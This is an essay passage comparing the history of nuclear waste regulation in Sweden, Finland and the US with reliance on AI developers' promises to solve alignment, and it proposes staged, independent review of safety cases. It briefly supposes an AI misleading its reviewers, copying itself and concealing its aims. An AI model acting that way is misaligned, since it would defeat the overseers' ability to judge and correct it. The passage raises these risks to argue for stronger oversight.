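Under Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977, the owner of a new reactor could not load fuel until it had shown how and where the waste could be stored with absolute safety. The industry set up a joint research project and produced its first storage design within about a year. The government asked for more evidence about the bedrock, then let the reactors start. Sweden had 12 reactors by 1985, but construction of its waste repository began only in 2025.

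The Swedish law therefore produced a detailed design quickly, but progress on the repository was very slow because the law gave reactor owners no further reason to hurry once they had permission to load fuel. The design was still valuable, and the Finnish repository uses a version of it. Its owner, Posiva, will seal spent fuel in cast-iron containers with a thick copper shell, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and bury them about 430 metres deep in rock.

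Finland had no equivalent of the Stipulation Act when its first reactor started in 1977. It began planning for disposal in 1983, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*, and started digging its repository, Onkalo, in 2004. Finland too built its reactors before it had a place for their waste, and it took nearly half a century to license one. It evidently did not need a legal condition on new reactors to find a solution.

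But Finland's government could license Onkalo only if STUK, the radiation and nuclear safety authority, supported the application. Posiva applied in December 2021, and the ministry in charge asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. Posiva then had to answer further questions about its evidence, partly because it had changed the design. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans and still had to show how the new clay would affect safety over at least tens of thousands of years. The ministry extended STUK's deadline three times.

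STUK finally approved the repository in August 2026, and the government granted the licence in October. Posiva can't bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the site, and Posiva has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must send STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

Nobody can watch a repository for tens of thousands of years before approving it, so STUK had to judge a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that something is safe enough for a stated use. Anyone approving a very capable AI would face the same kind of task, since the most important claims about its alignment are also hard to test directly. STUK's review shows that an independent body can make a company keep working on a safety case until the gaps are filled. However, an AI might try to mislead its reviewers,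 unlike the copper, clay and rock that STUK was judging.

Finland's task was also smaller than America's. Onkalo is licensed for 6,500 tonnes of fuel from five reactors, and ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports that Posiva belongs to the two companies that run those reactors. The United States might have 150,000 tonnes by 2050. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 containers a year, each holding about two tonnes, and burying the American fuel at that rate would take nearly 1,300 years. Posiva's chief executive also credited Finland's social stability and predictable conditions, which a regulator cannot provide.

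### How closely AI resembles nuclear waste

Nuclear power resembles automated alignment most closely in who gained and when. Utilities and their customers got electricity immediately and left most of the cost of disposal for later. AI developers similarly earn money from their models now and rely on future research to make later ones safe. In both cases, the organisations making the promise also needed people to believe it. The NRC had to express confidence to keep licensing reactors, and frontier developers need investors and staff to believe that their plans can work.

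Both promises also became vaguer. The NRC went from naming years to saying "when necessary". OpenAI's 2023 plan had a four-year deadline, but its 2026 plan has no date for solving alignment. An honest forecaster might have good reasons to drop a date in either case, but without one, a government that relied on the promise would need some other way to tell that the promise was failing.

The promise about nuclear waste, however, was a formal finding by a regulator. Opponents could challenge it in court, and they eventually forced the regulator to study what would happen if the finding was wrong. No government body has found that AI will solve alignment, so developers can't use such a finding to get a licence, but critics also have nothing comparable to challenge.

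The biggest difference is that spent fuel can be stored while people wait for a permanent solution. Utilities have stored it for decades longer than they planned without a catastrophe. The delay added some risk because they packed fuel more densely into pools, where a loss of water could start a fire. But the fuel stays where it is put, and operators can measure a leak and usually have time to respond. Waste storage therefore does well on warning and fallback, two of the earlier tests for reasonable reliance.

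A long delay is tolerable only if the yearly risk is very low. Suppose the promised solution arrives 50 years late. If the chance of a disaster in the meantime is 0.01 percent a year, the total risk over those years is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the total is about 64 percent. Nobody knows the yearly risk from a very capable AI that might be misaligned, but unlike spent fuel, such an AI could copy itself, conceal its aims or help to build a more dangerous successor.

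Building first also had benefits. Nuclear plants have supplied about a fifth of America's electricity for decades with very low carbon emissions. Without them, some of that electricity would have come from coal plants, whose air pollution kills people. Someone who knew in 1970 that the country would have no permanent waste repository in 2026 could still reasonably have chosen to build the reactors. A broken promise doesn't prove the decision it supported was wrong, and AI could bring large benefits too.

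Nuclear waste is also a single case, and critics of AI developers may choose it because it went badly. Many cities, by contrast, built sewers long before they could treat sewage, polluted their rivers for decades, and then built treatment works. Neither history helps estimate the chance that AI will solve alignment, because that depends on technical facts about AI.

The nuclear record is more useful for designing rules. A regulator that accepts a developer's plan for automated alignment could require a study of what happens if the plan fails, before the developer builds anything that depends on the plan. American regulators carried out such a study for nuclear waste only after a court ordered one, 28 years after their first formal finding of confidence in waste disposal.

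The regulator could also avoid the weakness in Sweden's law by setting conditions for each stage of development. A developer might need evidence that its AI researcher is trustworthy before giving it more independence, and further evidence before training a more capable successor. If the only condition came at the start, the developer could meet it with a convincing design and then take decades over the rest. An independent body would have to judge the evidence at each stage, and it should be able to reject it without putting its own budget or earlier forecasts at risk.
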